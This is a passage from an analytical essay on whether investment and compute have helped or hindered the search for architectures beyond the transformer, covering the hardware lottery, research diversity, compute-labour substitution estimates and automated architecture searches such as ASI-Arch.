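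Its main evidence is that investment in AI compute grew by more than three orders of magnitude while the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. This refutes the claim that better algorithms always lower total spending, but it doesn't show that better algorithms raised spending. Investors might have spent just as much for other reasons, and the spending might have produced the better algorithms, since richer companies can run more experiments.

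Epoch AI's data complicate the idea that the transformer set off the growth in compute. Compute for the largest models grew 6.9 times a year up to June 2020 but only about 4.2 times a year after 2018 (the periods overlap because they come from separate fits). If the transformer had set off the growth, we might expect it to have sped up after 2017. Compute for image recognition and game-playing systems was also growing fast before the transformer existed. The burst of growth was in language models, but Epoch AI has little data on these before June 2017, so we can't check how fast their compute was growing when they used LSTMs.

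Most plausibly, the transformer directed an existing boom toward language, then gave companies a reason to keep spending once training runs needed expensive dedicated clusters. No one knows how much spending would have grown without it. Another architecture might have had the same effect a few years later.

The newer changes may also have led companies to spend more. Moonshot could have used the 2.5-fold efficiency gain it claims for K3 to train a model as good as K2 for less money. Instead it went from about one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, didn't sell K3 as a cheap substitute for the leading models. If better architectures regularly lead companies to spend more, the correlation between spending and adopted changes overstates how much the money contributed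 to the architectures.

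## Why might more compute and money help or hinder architectural change?

Money can help the search for new architectures by paying for experiments large enough to show that an idea is good, and for laboratories willing to take a risk on one. At the same time, it can hinder the search by paying for chips, software and careers that depend on the transformer. Or it may make little difference, because the transformer could already be close to the best design for today's chips and data.

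### Larger experiments make some ideas easier to find

A richer laboratory can try more ideas. Forethought adds that a larger experiment can make a good idea easier to recognise.

A new design usually starts at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years tuning the old one and the first version of the new one is often clumsy. If the new design's compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale, a larger experiment doesn't help it overcome this disadvantage. But if the gain grows with compute, it outweighs the disadvantage once the experiment is large enough.

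The lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models suggest how large this effect is. Compared with an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a well-built transformer has a gain of about 8. If a team built its first transformer so badly that it wasted nine tenths of its compute, the gain would be 0.8, and the transformer would look worse than the LSTM. Compared with an LSTM trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, the well-built transformer has a gain of about 100, and even the bad one has a gain of about 10. Forethought concludes that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, somebody soon would, since even an awful version would obviously beat an LSTM.

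In Forethought's account, new groups of ideas become discoverable as the largest affordable experiment grows, and more researchers explore each group as the experiments it requires get cheaper. Late discovery also does less harm than one might expect, because an idea with a gain of 3 today might have a gain of 100 by the time somebody finds it.

This argument depends on how many undiscovered designs have gains that grow with compute. Few examples are known, mainly the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and probably mixture of experts. Finding such designs also may not require the largest budgets. The run of 10²⁰ FLOP in the example would take about 70 hours on one H100 and cost roughly $105 to $210 in rental fees. For an idea like the transformer, cheap compute for everyone would have been enough. Only ideas whose gains appear at much larger amounts of compute need a frontier company's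 budget, and nobody knows whether such ideas exist.

If Forethought is right, the lack of a full replacement for the transformer since 2017 is also more informative than it looks. Training compute has grown so much since then that a design whose advantage grows steeply with compute should stand out by now, if somebody has tried it at large scale.

### Companies that bet on other designs

Abundant capital can fund such trials outside the largest companies. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion. He admitted that others had raised much more, but argued that they use much of their compute to serve customers and devote much of their research effort to product features, so what they have left for research is closer to what SSI has.

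OpenAI still spends far more than SSI in total, with about $5 billion going to R&D compute in 2024 alone. But SSI only has to compete with OpenAI's spending on new ideas. If OpenAI put 1 per cent of that $5 billion, or $50 million, into architecture, SSI could match it with about 1.7 per cent of the money it has raised.

It isn't clear that SSI is looking for a new architecture, though. Sutskever said the basic weakness of current models is that they generalise poorly, but he declined to describe his remedy, which could be a new way of training. It's also unclear whether AMI Labs, the company Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, is looking for a new architecture. LeCun wants models to predict abstract representations of the world rather than words or pixels, but this is a training objective, and his earlier models of this type used transformers.

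Sakana AI and Liquid AI have changed the network itself. According to VentureBeat, a Sakana employee proposed a "continuous thought machine", a network whose artificial neurons synchronise somewhat like neurons in a brain. He thought a previous employer or a university would have discouraged him, but Sakana gave him a week to explore the idea, and it later became a spotlight paper at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Liquid AI raised $250 million in late 2024 in a round led by the chip maker AMD. Most layers in its 2025 LFM2 models are short convolutions, and the rest use attention.

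These examples show that investors will pay for unusual designs. But none of the four companies has yet produced a model that rivals the leading transformers, and a conference spotlight is weak evidence that a design will work at scale.

### Chips that favour the reigning design

An idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hooker (2020) named this the "hardware lottery". Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms decades before deep networks worked well, but ordinary processors were bad at large matrix multiplications. GPUs, developed for graphics and video games, were much better at them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

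The same chips can hold back designs that need other operations. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard on capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotation and the spatial arrangement of parts better than convolutional networks. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, because some of their steps don't fit the matrix multiplications those chips are optimised for.

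Chip makers have good reason to optimise for models that people already use. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and the investment pays off only if customers use the chip for more than three years. As sales of transformers grow, companies fit chips and software to them more closely, which makes it harder for other architectures to compete. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to generative AI and warns that developers may neglect text diffusion, although a diffusion model can use a transformer.

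Money could also make new architectures less dependent on existing hardware. Even $80 million is less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, so a large company could afford to develop a chip for another architecture. It would be harder to shorten the development time or find enough customers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers write algorithms and software for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which would also help create a market for it.

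Developers have mostly adapted the transformer's main rivals to existing chips. xLSTM and linear attention, for example, use forms of recurrence that let a GPU process many positions in parallel during training. Existing hardware therefore favors alternatives that engineers can rewrite in this way. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks might have failed anyway.

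### Pressure, safe bets and success

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors and now Sakana's chief technology officer, said at the TED AI conference in October 2025 that all the interest, money and talent in AI had "somehow caused the narrowing of the research that we're doing". He blamed investors who want returns and a field so crowded that a researcher must assume three or four other groups are working on nearly the same thing. He said these pressures lead people to rush out papers and choose safe projects. Even someone hired for a million dollars a year, in his view, may feel pressure to prove their worth quickly instead of trying a wild idea.

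Jones contrasted this with the origin of the transformer, which he said grew out of lunch conversations and whiteboard scribbles, with no pressure from management. But Google paid for the researchers' salaries and GPUs, and a wealthy company can give its researchers freedom that a poorer one can't. His story is therefore better evidence that pressure hinders new architectures than that money does. He also has a stake in this argument, because Sakana recruits people by offering that freedom.

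Some of what Jones describes doesn't depend on the boom. He recalled that before 2017 researchers kept adjusting recurrent networks for small gains, so the field had already settled on one type of design when budgets were far smaller. He also said the transformer works so well that people have stopped looking for something better. That could happen with any successful technology, however much money is invested in it.

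Sutskever gave Patel a slightly different diagnosis. He said scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so that everyone started doing the same thing and there are now more companies than ideas. Companies liked scaling because they knew that more data and compute would improve a model, whereas a research project might produce nothing. He dates this period to roughly 2020 to 2025 and expects it to end, because he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. On his account, large budgets crowded out new ideas only while scaling was a safer way to spend the money.

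Economists have described similar behaviour in other industries. In a 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and working on an alternative that is currently worse. Society may need the alternative later, but the researchers who work on it now won't receive most of the benefit, so too many choose the dominant technology. Applied to AI, the model suggests that extra money would mostly go to transformers unless somebody set it aside for other designs.

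### Has AI research become narrower?

Jones and Sutskever know the field well, but their claims need data. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, come closest to a direct test. They collected 1.84 million scientific preprints posted up to August 2020, identified the ones about AI, and used software to sort the words in their abstracts into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity in three ways. One of them, the Rao-Stirling index, is essentially

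$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two topics, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. The index is high when research is spread evenly over topics that have little to do with each other.

Diversity by this index rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning took off, and then stayed flat from 2017. A simpler measure of how evenly papers cover the topics shows the same pattern. The third measure, which doesn't account for how many papers each topic has, levelled off earlier. "Narrowing" is therefore too strong a word for the main result. Investment grew throughout both periods, so its growth alone doesn't explain why diversity rose and then levelled off.

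Company research covered a narrower range. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, and the samples with company authors were less diverse on every measure. The difference was much less certain when they compared individual organisations. For 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, they estimated how diversity from 2018 to 2020 depended on the year, the number of papers and whether the organisation was a company. Companies were less diverse in eight of the nine simplest versions, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only two.

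The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The estimates for single organisations are very uncertain, but if they are right, prestige or competition could matter as much as private money.

The larger problem for studying architectures is that topics such as advertising, medical imaging and robotics reveal little about network design. A laboratory could study only language and still try ten architectures. Recurrent networks, one of the few topics about a specific architecture, were more common in company papers than elsewhere. The data also stop in 2020, before most of the growth in spending on language models.

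### Who can still take part?

Companies dominate large-scale training. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and selected those in the top quarter by compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams built about 81 per cent.

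The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry also rose, from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020, according to a *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, presented in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, found that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities increased their participation in major AI conferences after 2012. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the growing gap between large firms and other universities to unequal access to compute.

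The gap in computing power between industry and academia is much smaller in ordinary experiments than in large training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021 and found that teams with industry members used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. A fivefold disadvantage wouldn't have prevented a university group from inventing the transformer, which took eight GPUs, but it would have been a serious obstacle to showing that the design worked at the scale of GPT-3.

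Universities also responded by studying the models that companies released. NeurIPS papers on Google's BERT and its close relatives more than tripled from 2019 to 2021, to 65, or about 3 per cent of the conference. Besiroglu and colleagues note that such open models can become standards before competing designs can develop. Companies' choices also spread through citations. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that AI papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as other AI papers.

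Barnett attributes only 7 of the 36 innovations in his catalogue to academia, including only 1 of the 8 architectural changes (RMSNorm). However, the catalogue covers only innovations used in two company-built transformers, so it probably overstates the role of companies.

Universities did much better with more radical ideas. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio were academics when they added attention to translation, and Mamba and the LSTM also came from academia. This suggests a rough division of labour in which university researchers propose many of the new ways to carry information along a sequence, and companies refine them and show that they work at scale. This pattern fits the idea that money matters most after the invention, but a handful of famous cases can't establish it.

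### Small teams and disruptive papers

Large budgets tend to bring large teams, and there is some evidence that large teams produce less radical work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured how far each one displaced the work it built on, using a disruption index:

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

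Here $n_i$ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ the number that cite both, and $n_k$ the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means later researchers used the paper and stopped citing its references. A negative score means they mostly cited the paper together with its references.

Smaller teams tended to score higher. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it isn't only due to different kinds of researchers. The transformer had eight authors, a fairly large team by this study's standards, while Shazeer published SwiGLU, a change to one component, alone. Two cases can't refute a statistical tendency, but they show that we can infer little from it about any particular architecture.

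Critics have found several problems with the index. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli point out that reference lists have grown longer. This makes a later paper more likely to cite at least one of the same sources, which raises $n_j$ and $n_k$ and pushes $D$ towards zero even if science hasn't changed. Because teams have also grown over time, comparing papers across years can create a false link between team size and disruption. Missing data can also distort the index. If a database has lost a paper's references, $n_j$ and $n_k$ are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as long as it has been cited.

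Citation habits would also affect an architecture's score. Many papers that use the transformer also cite earlier work on attention, which lowers the transformer's score even though it displaced the LSTM almost completely. Team size is only a loose proxy for money, because a company with a billion-dollar budget can let three people work alone if it is patient enough.

### Is the transformer already close to the best?

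Perhaps no architecture is much better than current ones for today's chips and data, which would explain why investment has neither helped researchers find one nor kept them from finding it. The best evidence is that, at similar compute, xLSTM at least matched the transformer's loss and convolutional networks caught up with vision transformers. If very different ways of mixing information perform about equally well, inventing another may bring little gain.

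This would explain why researchers proposed so many designs while the transformer remained the standard, but it fits the newest models less well. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and many other leading open models of 2024 and 2025 still used full attention in every layer. Only 2 of the 32 models from autumn 2026 in Raschka's gallery do, mainly because full attention takes so much memory and computation on long texts. The original transformer may therefore be close to the best for training loss on moderately long texts, but other designs clearly need less memory and computation to run on a million tokens.

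The comparisons may also make the alternatives look more alike than they are. xLSTM's developers borrowed the transformer's alternating layers and designed the model for the same chips. Designs that differ more might do much better or much worse, but researchers rarely train them at large scale.

Hooker points to the human brain as a reason to expect something better, since it runs about 85 billion neurons on roughly the power of an electric shaver. Sutskever stresses that people learn from far less data than current models. These comparisons show that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that a better architecture for GPUs exists, because the brain's advantage could come from its learning rule, its physical hardware or what evolution built into it.

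### What would separate the explanations?

The three explanations predict different results in experiments that researchers could run:

| Experiment | If compute makes new designs visible | If chips and incentives hold them back | If the transformer is near the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train neglected designs at several sizes, with as much tuning as the transformer | Clear gains appear, but only in the larger runs | Some designs win clearly, even in smaller runs | No design wins by much at any size |
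| Run the same designs on several kinds of chip | The ranking changes little | Some designs that lose on GPUs win on other chips | The transformer stays near the top on GPUs |
| Give randomly chosen groups more compute, more freedom or both | More compute is enough to produce better designs | Freedom matters more than compute | Neither produces much |

The first experiment is affordable. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 hours on one H100 at 40 per cent of peak speed, which costs $10,500 to $21,000 at the rental prices used earlier. Running twenty designs once each would cost $210,000 to $420,000, though proper tuning could multiply that several times. Even if none of them won, a better design might have been left out, or the gains might appear only with more compute.

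Testing on different chips is harder, because a fair comparison needs well-optimised software for every combination of chip and architecture. Engineers have spent years writing such software for transformers on GPUs. A rival architecture could perform worse on a new chip only because nobody had optimised its software for that chip.

The third experiment comes closest to testing whether money helps, but it would take years, and good architectures are so rare that a small programme might find none even if funding helps. SSI and Sakana offer an informal version of the experiment, since both have money and claim to protect their researchers from commercial pressure. A success at either would show that such a laboratory can find a better design, but without a comparison group it would be hard to say whether the money or the freedom was responsible.

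## Can compute take the place of researchers in finding architectures?

Compute could replace researchers in two ways. It could let the same staff run more experiments, or it could run programs that generate and test designs themselves. Economists have tried to measure the first effect from company data and got contradictory results. Computer scientists have tried the second approach for decades. The best-known recent searches have found many improved versions of existing designs but no new kind of architecture.

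### Research effort and the stock of ideas

Economists describe research with a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI companies:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of a company's algorithms, and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves. $F$ is research effort, which combines research compute, $K$, and researchers' labour, $L$. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. $\theta$ only sets the scale.

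The exponent $\phi$ describes how the ideas already found affect the search for the next ones. If it is below 1, steady effort brings smaller and smaller percentage gains. With $\phi = 0$, for example, a year's effort always adds the same amount. If that amount is 1, it doubles a quality of 1 but raises a quality of 10 by only a tenth.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found such diminishing returns everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. One of their examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

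Nobody seems to have done this calculation for architectures, and it would be hard to do. $A$ also covers optimisers and other training methods, and companies don't disclose how many people work on architecture alone. Progress in architecture is also uneven. If we measure the field's productivity by how often a new architecture replaces the old one, it was very high in 2017 and close to zero for years afterwards.

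### When compute doubles and staff do not

The benefit of giving a fixed number of researchers more compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, $\sigma$. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by $\sigma$ per cent. Compute and researchers are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either one holds research back.

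Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for $F$ in which $\sigma$ is constant. With equal weights for the two inputs, it is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

and at $\sigma = 1$ it becomes $\sqrt{KL}$. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each and hires nobody:

| Elasticity | Research effort after compute doubles | Research effort after compute grows 1,000-fold |
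|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 270 |

The last three rows differ little after one doubling of compute but widely after a thousandfold increase. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of compute can more than double the effort. Training compute for leading language models has grown far more than a thousandfold since 2017, so the elasticity could matter a great deal.

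*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula with an elasticity of 1 and gives labour a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70 per cent of R&D spending in American statistics. With that weight, a thousandfold increase in the other inputs would raise research effort only eightfold. But the 70 per cent is an average over all kinds of R&D, and labour's share may be very different at companies that spend billions on chips.

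### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI laboratories directly. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, training compute and GPU rental prices from Epoch AI, and wages from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They then fitted

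$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

In their second version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than compute as such. The number of such experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are reliable, the factor is 1,000. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers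 are useless without extra experiments, and vice versa.

The two versions disagree because they measure the price of research differently. If a FLOP becomes four times cheaper while the largest models take 40 times as much compute, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Suppose companies also spend a growing share of their research budget on compute. Measured per FLOP, the price has fallen, so they seem to be substituting compute for labour. Measured per full-size experiment, the price has risen, so they apparently can't do without it.

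| Sample or method | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the last row differs somewhat because its elasticity for raw compute falls below 1.

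The second column has a deeper problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, which helps to explain why the fit looks almost perfect. Once training compute cancels out, the −0.10 shows only that headcount barely moved with relative prices when training compute stayed the same, which is very indirect evidence about whether researchers and experiments are complements.

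So the data don't show which of the two versions is right, and later work hasn't settled it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it out of its model.

Whether raw compute is the right measure for architecture research depends on how large an experiment must be to show that a design is good. Eight GPUs were enough to show the transformer's advantage. If the same is true of the next architecture, raw compute is the right measure, and today's budgets allow an enormous number of attempts. But if a design has to be tested near the size of the largest models, and the compute needed to train those models grows a hundredfold along with the budget, the number of possible experiments stays the same.

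### Automated search before language models

Programs that design neural networks go back to around 1990. One well-known method, NEAT (2002), by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, began with very small networks and added neurons and connections by random mutation. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google made the best-known modern attempt in 2016. In their neural architecture search, a small recurrent network called the controller described an image-recognition network through a series of choices, such as the size of a filter or a connection between two layers. A program built that network, trained it and measured its accuracy, then adjusted the controller so that choices leading to high accuracy became more likely.

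The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs. Google researchers later reported that it took 28 days, or about 22,400 GPU-days. That is some 165 times the GPU time of the runs reported in the transformer paper, though on older GPUs. The search produced an image network about as good as the best human designs. A similar search produced a recurrent unit that beat the LSTM on a small collection of newspaper text but never replaced it. Automated search had more lasting success in image recognition, where many engineers adopted EfficientNet, a 2019 family of networks developed from such a search.

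Two later Google projects applied the idea to the transformer. For the Evolved Transformer (2019), David So, Chen Liang and Le started with a population of transformers. Their program repeatedly copied a good one, changed the copy at random, trained it and removed weak designs. The best design matched the translation quality of the original big transformer with 37.6 per cent fewer parameters. Google used it in its 2020 chatbot Meena, but Meena's successor, LaMDA, used an ordinary transformer.

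Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that that search would take about 32,600 hours on Google's TPU chips. David Patterson and colleagues at Google later argued that their resulting energy estimate was almost 19 times too high, partly because the search had used a scaled-down model.

Primer (2021), also led by So, searched over programs made of basic mathematical operations instead of ready-made layers. Most of its gain came from squaring the output of the activation function and adding a short convolution after the queries, keys and values. The team reported that a model with 500 million parameters needed a quarter of the usual training compute. Nvidia later used the squared activation in some of its Nemotron models. Short convolutions are common in linear-attention models, though other researchers also arrived at them in other ways. The complete Primer design never became standard.

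### ASI-Arch and its straight line

These programs could only combine parts that people had given them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, removed this restriction by letting language models write the code for new designs. Their system, ASI-Arch, started with DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that corrects its memory instead of only adding to it:

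$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \beta_i\, k_i \left(v_i - S_{i-1}^{\top} k_i\right)^{\top}$$

The memory $S_{i-1}$ predicts a value for the new key $k_i$. DeltaNet stores only the difference between the true value $v_i$ and that prediction, multiplied by a learned strength $\beta_i$. Each round of ASI-Arch's search goes as follows:

1. The program picks one of the ten best designs so far as a parent, and four other good designs as examples.
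2. A language model reads them, along with past results and notes on relevant papers, then proposes a change and writes the code.
3. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat an old idea or contain errors, such as letting the network see later tokens.
4. The program trains a version with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. It scores the design on loss, benchmark results and a language model's opinion, in equal parts.
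5. A language model analyses the outcome and stores its conclusions for later rounds.

The system ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $30,000 to $60,000 at the H100 rental prices used earlier. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the training runs took about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 28 times the transformer's total.

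Xu and colleagues plotted the number of state-of-the-art designs against the number of experiments and got nearly a straight line. The first version of the paper, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, called this the first scaling law for scientific discovery. The current version drops that phrase but still concludes that "breakthroughs grow steadily with compute".

A straight line is weak evidence for this, because every proposal is compared with the same baseline, DeltaNet. If each proposal has the same chance of beating it, the number of successes rises in a straight line even if the hundredth success is no better than the first. The total of 105 also depends on how many designs the team chose to retrain.

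The gains are small too. The best of the five finalists averaged 52.01 per cent over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues describe this gain as nearly three times that of Mamba2, a human design, but Mamba2 gained only 0.34 points. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons between models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and ASI-Arch's finalists were trained on only 15 billion. In the same results, Gated DeltaNet, which is meant to improve on DeltaNet, scores 6.6 points lower on one benchmark, enough to lower its average by almost half a point.

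Picking winners from many noisy results also favors lucky designs. If 1,773 designs were all equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best score would still be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. Retesting at larger sizes removes some of these lucky winners. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the eight accuracy benchmarks the system had used during the search, but by 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence against overfitting, though it suggests at least as strongly that some of the gain was specific to the benchmarks used in the search.

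Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because all five finalists also predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet did, and that measure is steadier than benchmark scores. But they processed 18 to 32 per cent fewer tokens per second in training and used up to twice as much memory, so DeltaNet could have been trained on considerably more text in the same time. Two shorter reruns of the search reached similar scores. This shows that the process is repeatable, but not that its winners are better at large scale. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same gain, nearly three times Mamba2's, but apparently for the same design, so it isn't independent confirmation.

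### Better controls in 2026

Judging whether an architecture search is worth its compute requires comparing it with tuning the old design. Wijaya (2026) made this comparison in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, using models of about 8.6 million parameters. An AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could change anything in the training program in some runs, but only settings such as step sizes in others. Each of the 3,106 experiments took five minutes on a single GPU.

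On English text, changes to the architecture accounted for 81 per cent of the improvement. On text descriptions of drug-like molecules, the agent did better when it couldn't change the architecture. The useful changes it found included grouped-query attention and gated feed-forward layers, both of which people had already invented. Five minutes of training is also a rough test of a design. When Wijaya trained 20 designs for two hours as well, the correlation between the five-minute and two-hour rankings was only 0.54.

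In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network with interchangeable slots, and a conventional search then fills them.

The most ambitious project so far is from October 2026. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, set up a team of 16 agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent got a written profile of a different scientific background, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes as well as reading a shared record of results. The team had 80 turns. After everyone had had one, the next turn went to the agent with the highest value of

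$$\bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N_i}}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the agent's average reward, $N_i$ the number of turns it has had and $N$ the total for the team, with recent turns counting more. The first term favours agents whose ideas have worked, and the second gives a chance to those who have had few turns.

The search trained 63 designs with about 150 million parameters each. This took roughly 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 21 times the transformer's total, not counting the agents' computation. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, improves on Gated DeltaNet-2 by adding a second memory, a vector that contributes the same information to every query. After each token, the network corrects the vector first, then uses the remaining error to update the matrix memory.

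At 1.3 billion parameters and equal training compute, the new design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category, though often only slightly. Its advantage in retrieving details shrank from 21 points on the quick test used during the search to 4 points in a full test of the same small models, and to 0.4 points at 1.3 billion parameters. Its loss on Wikipedia text was about 0.02 lower.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the search with parts of the team's organisation removed. Every version had the same number of turns and trained a similar number of models, so these comparisons show what better use of a fixed budget can achieve. On a scale where Gated DeltaNet-2 scores 0, the full team's best design scored 1.04. The best score was 0.76 when agents simply took turns, 0.56 without private notes and 0.54 without the scientific backgrounds. The team without backgrounds found its best design on turn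 22 and did not improve on it in the remaining 58 turns. These results are what we would expect if compute and good ideas are complements, but each version ran only once, so luck could explain much of the difference.

### New variants and new families

The searches since 2016 have all produced variants within existing families, where a family is a group of designs that carry information along a sequence in basically the same way. For example, Context-First DeltaNet is still a form of linear attention, and Primer is still a transformer. A replacement for the transformer would probably require a new family.

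The rules of the searches made a radically different design unlikely. In Liu and colleagues' project, the agents could change only the recurrent part of the network and had to keep training time below 1.2 times the baseline's. ASI-Arch allowed more freedom in principle. But a language model scored its designs from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet set at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, so a radically different design could not score higher than an existing human-designed variant. A language model attributed 48.6 per cent of the ideas behind ASI-Arch's 105 best designs to published papers, 44.8 per cent to the system's own experiments and 6.6 per cent to original thought.

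AI agents also tend to imitate human methods when the rules let them choose their own. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, gave several agents six tasks, including image classification and time-series forecasting. They divided 327 human solutions into modules, listed the options people had used for each module, and compared the agents' methods with this scheme. Nearly half of the agents' methods had exactly the same combination of options as a human method, and 96.8 per cent fitted within the scheme.

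That last figure somewhat overstates the imitation, because a new option for an existing module still counted as inside the scheme. Human methods also fit the scheme because it was built from them, so the study can't show that people are more original. The agents had only 24 hours on one GPU and ten submissions per task, which encourages safe choices. None of the tasks was to design a language model's architecture.

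Companies use some improvements found by AI. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent. But those discoveries made existing calculations run faster and did not change the architecture. Humans designed the linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, and none of the leading open models described earlier is known to use a design from ASI-Arch.

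A search for new families would need different rules that keep it working on designs that perform worse at first, since a new kind of network usually starts out badly tuned. Liu and colleagues' agents did this once on a small scale, when one revision made retrieval worse and another agent used that result to find the winning design. A direct test would be to give a language model only research from before 2017 and ask it to improve on the LSTM. Success would prove little with today's models, because they have all been trained on text about the transformer.

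## Can small experiments show which architecture will win at large scale?

The automated searches tested their best designs at about a billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies sell. Nobody can afford to train every promising design at full size, so researchers train each existing design at several small sizes and extend the trends to forecast which would win. This works fairly well when one design is much better than another, but poorly when the difference is small.

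### A ladder of training runs

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, set out a standard version of this procedure for a public collection of architecture tests. A researcher compares a new design with an established one, using the same text and tokenizer for both:

1. Choose five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP.
2. At each budget, train four to six model sizes. Larger models get fewer tokens, so the compute stays the same.
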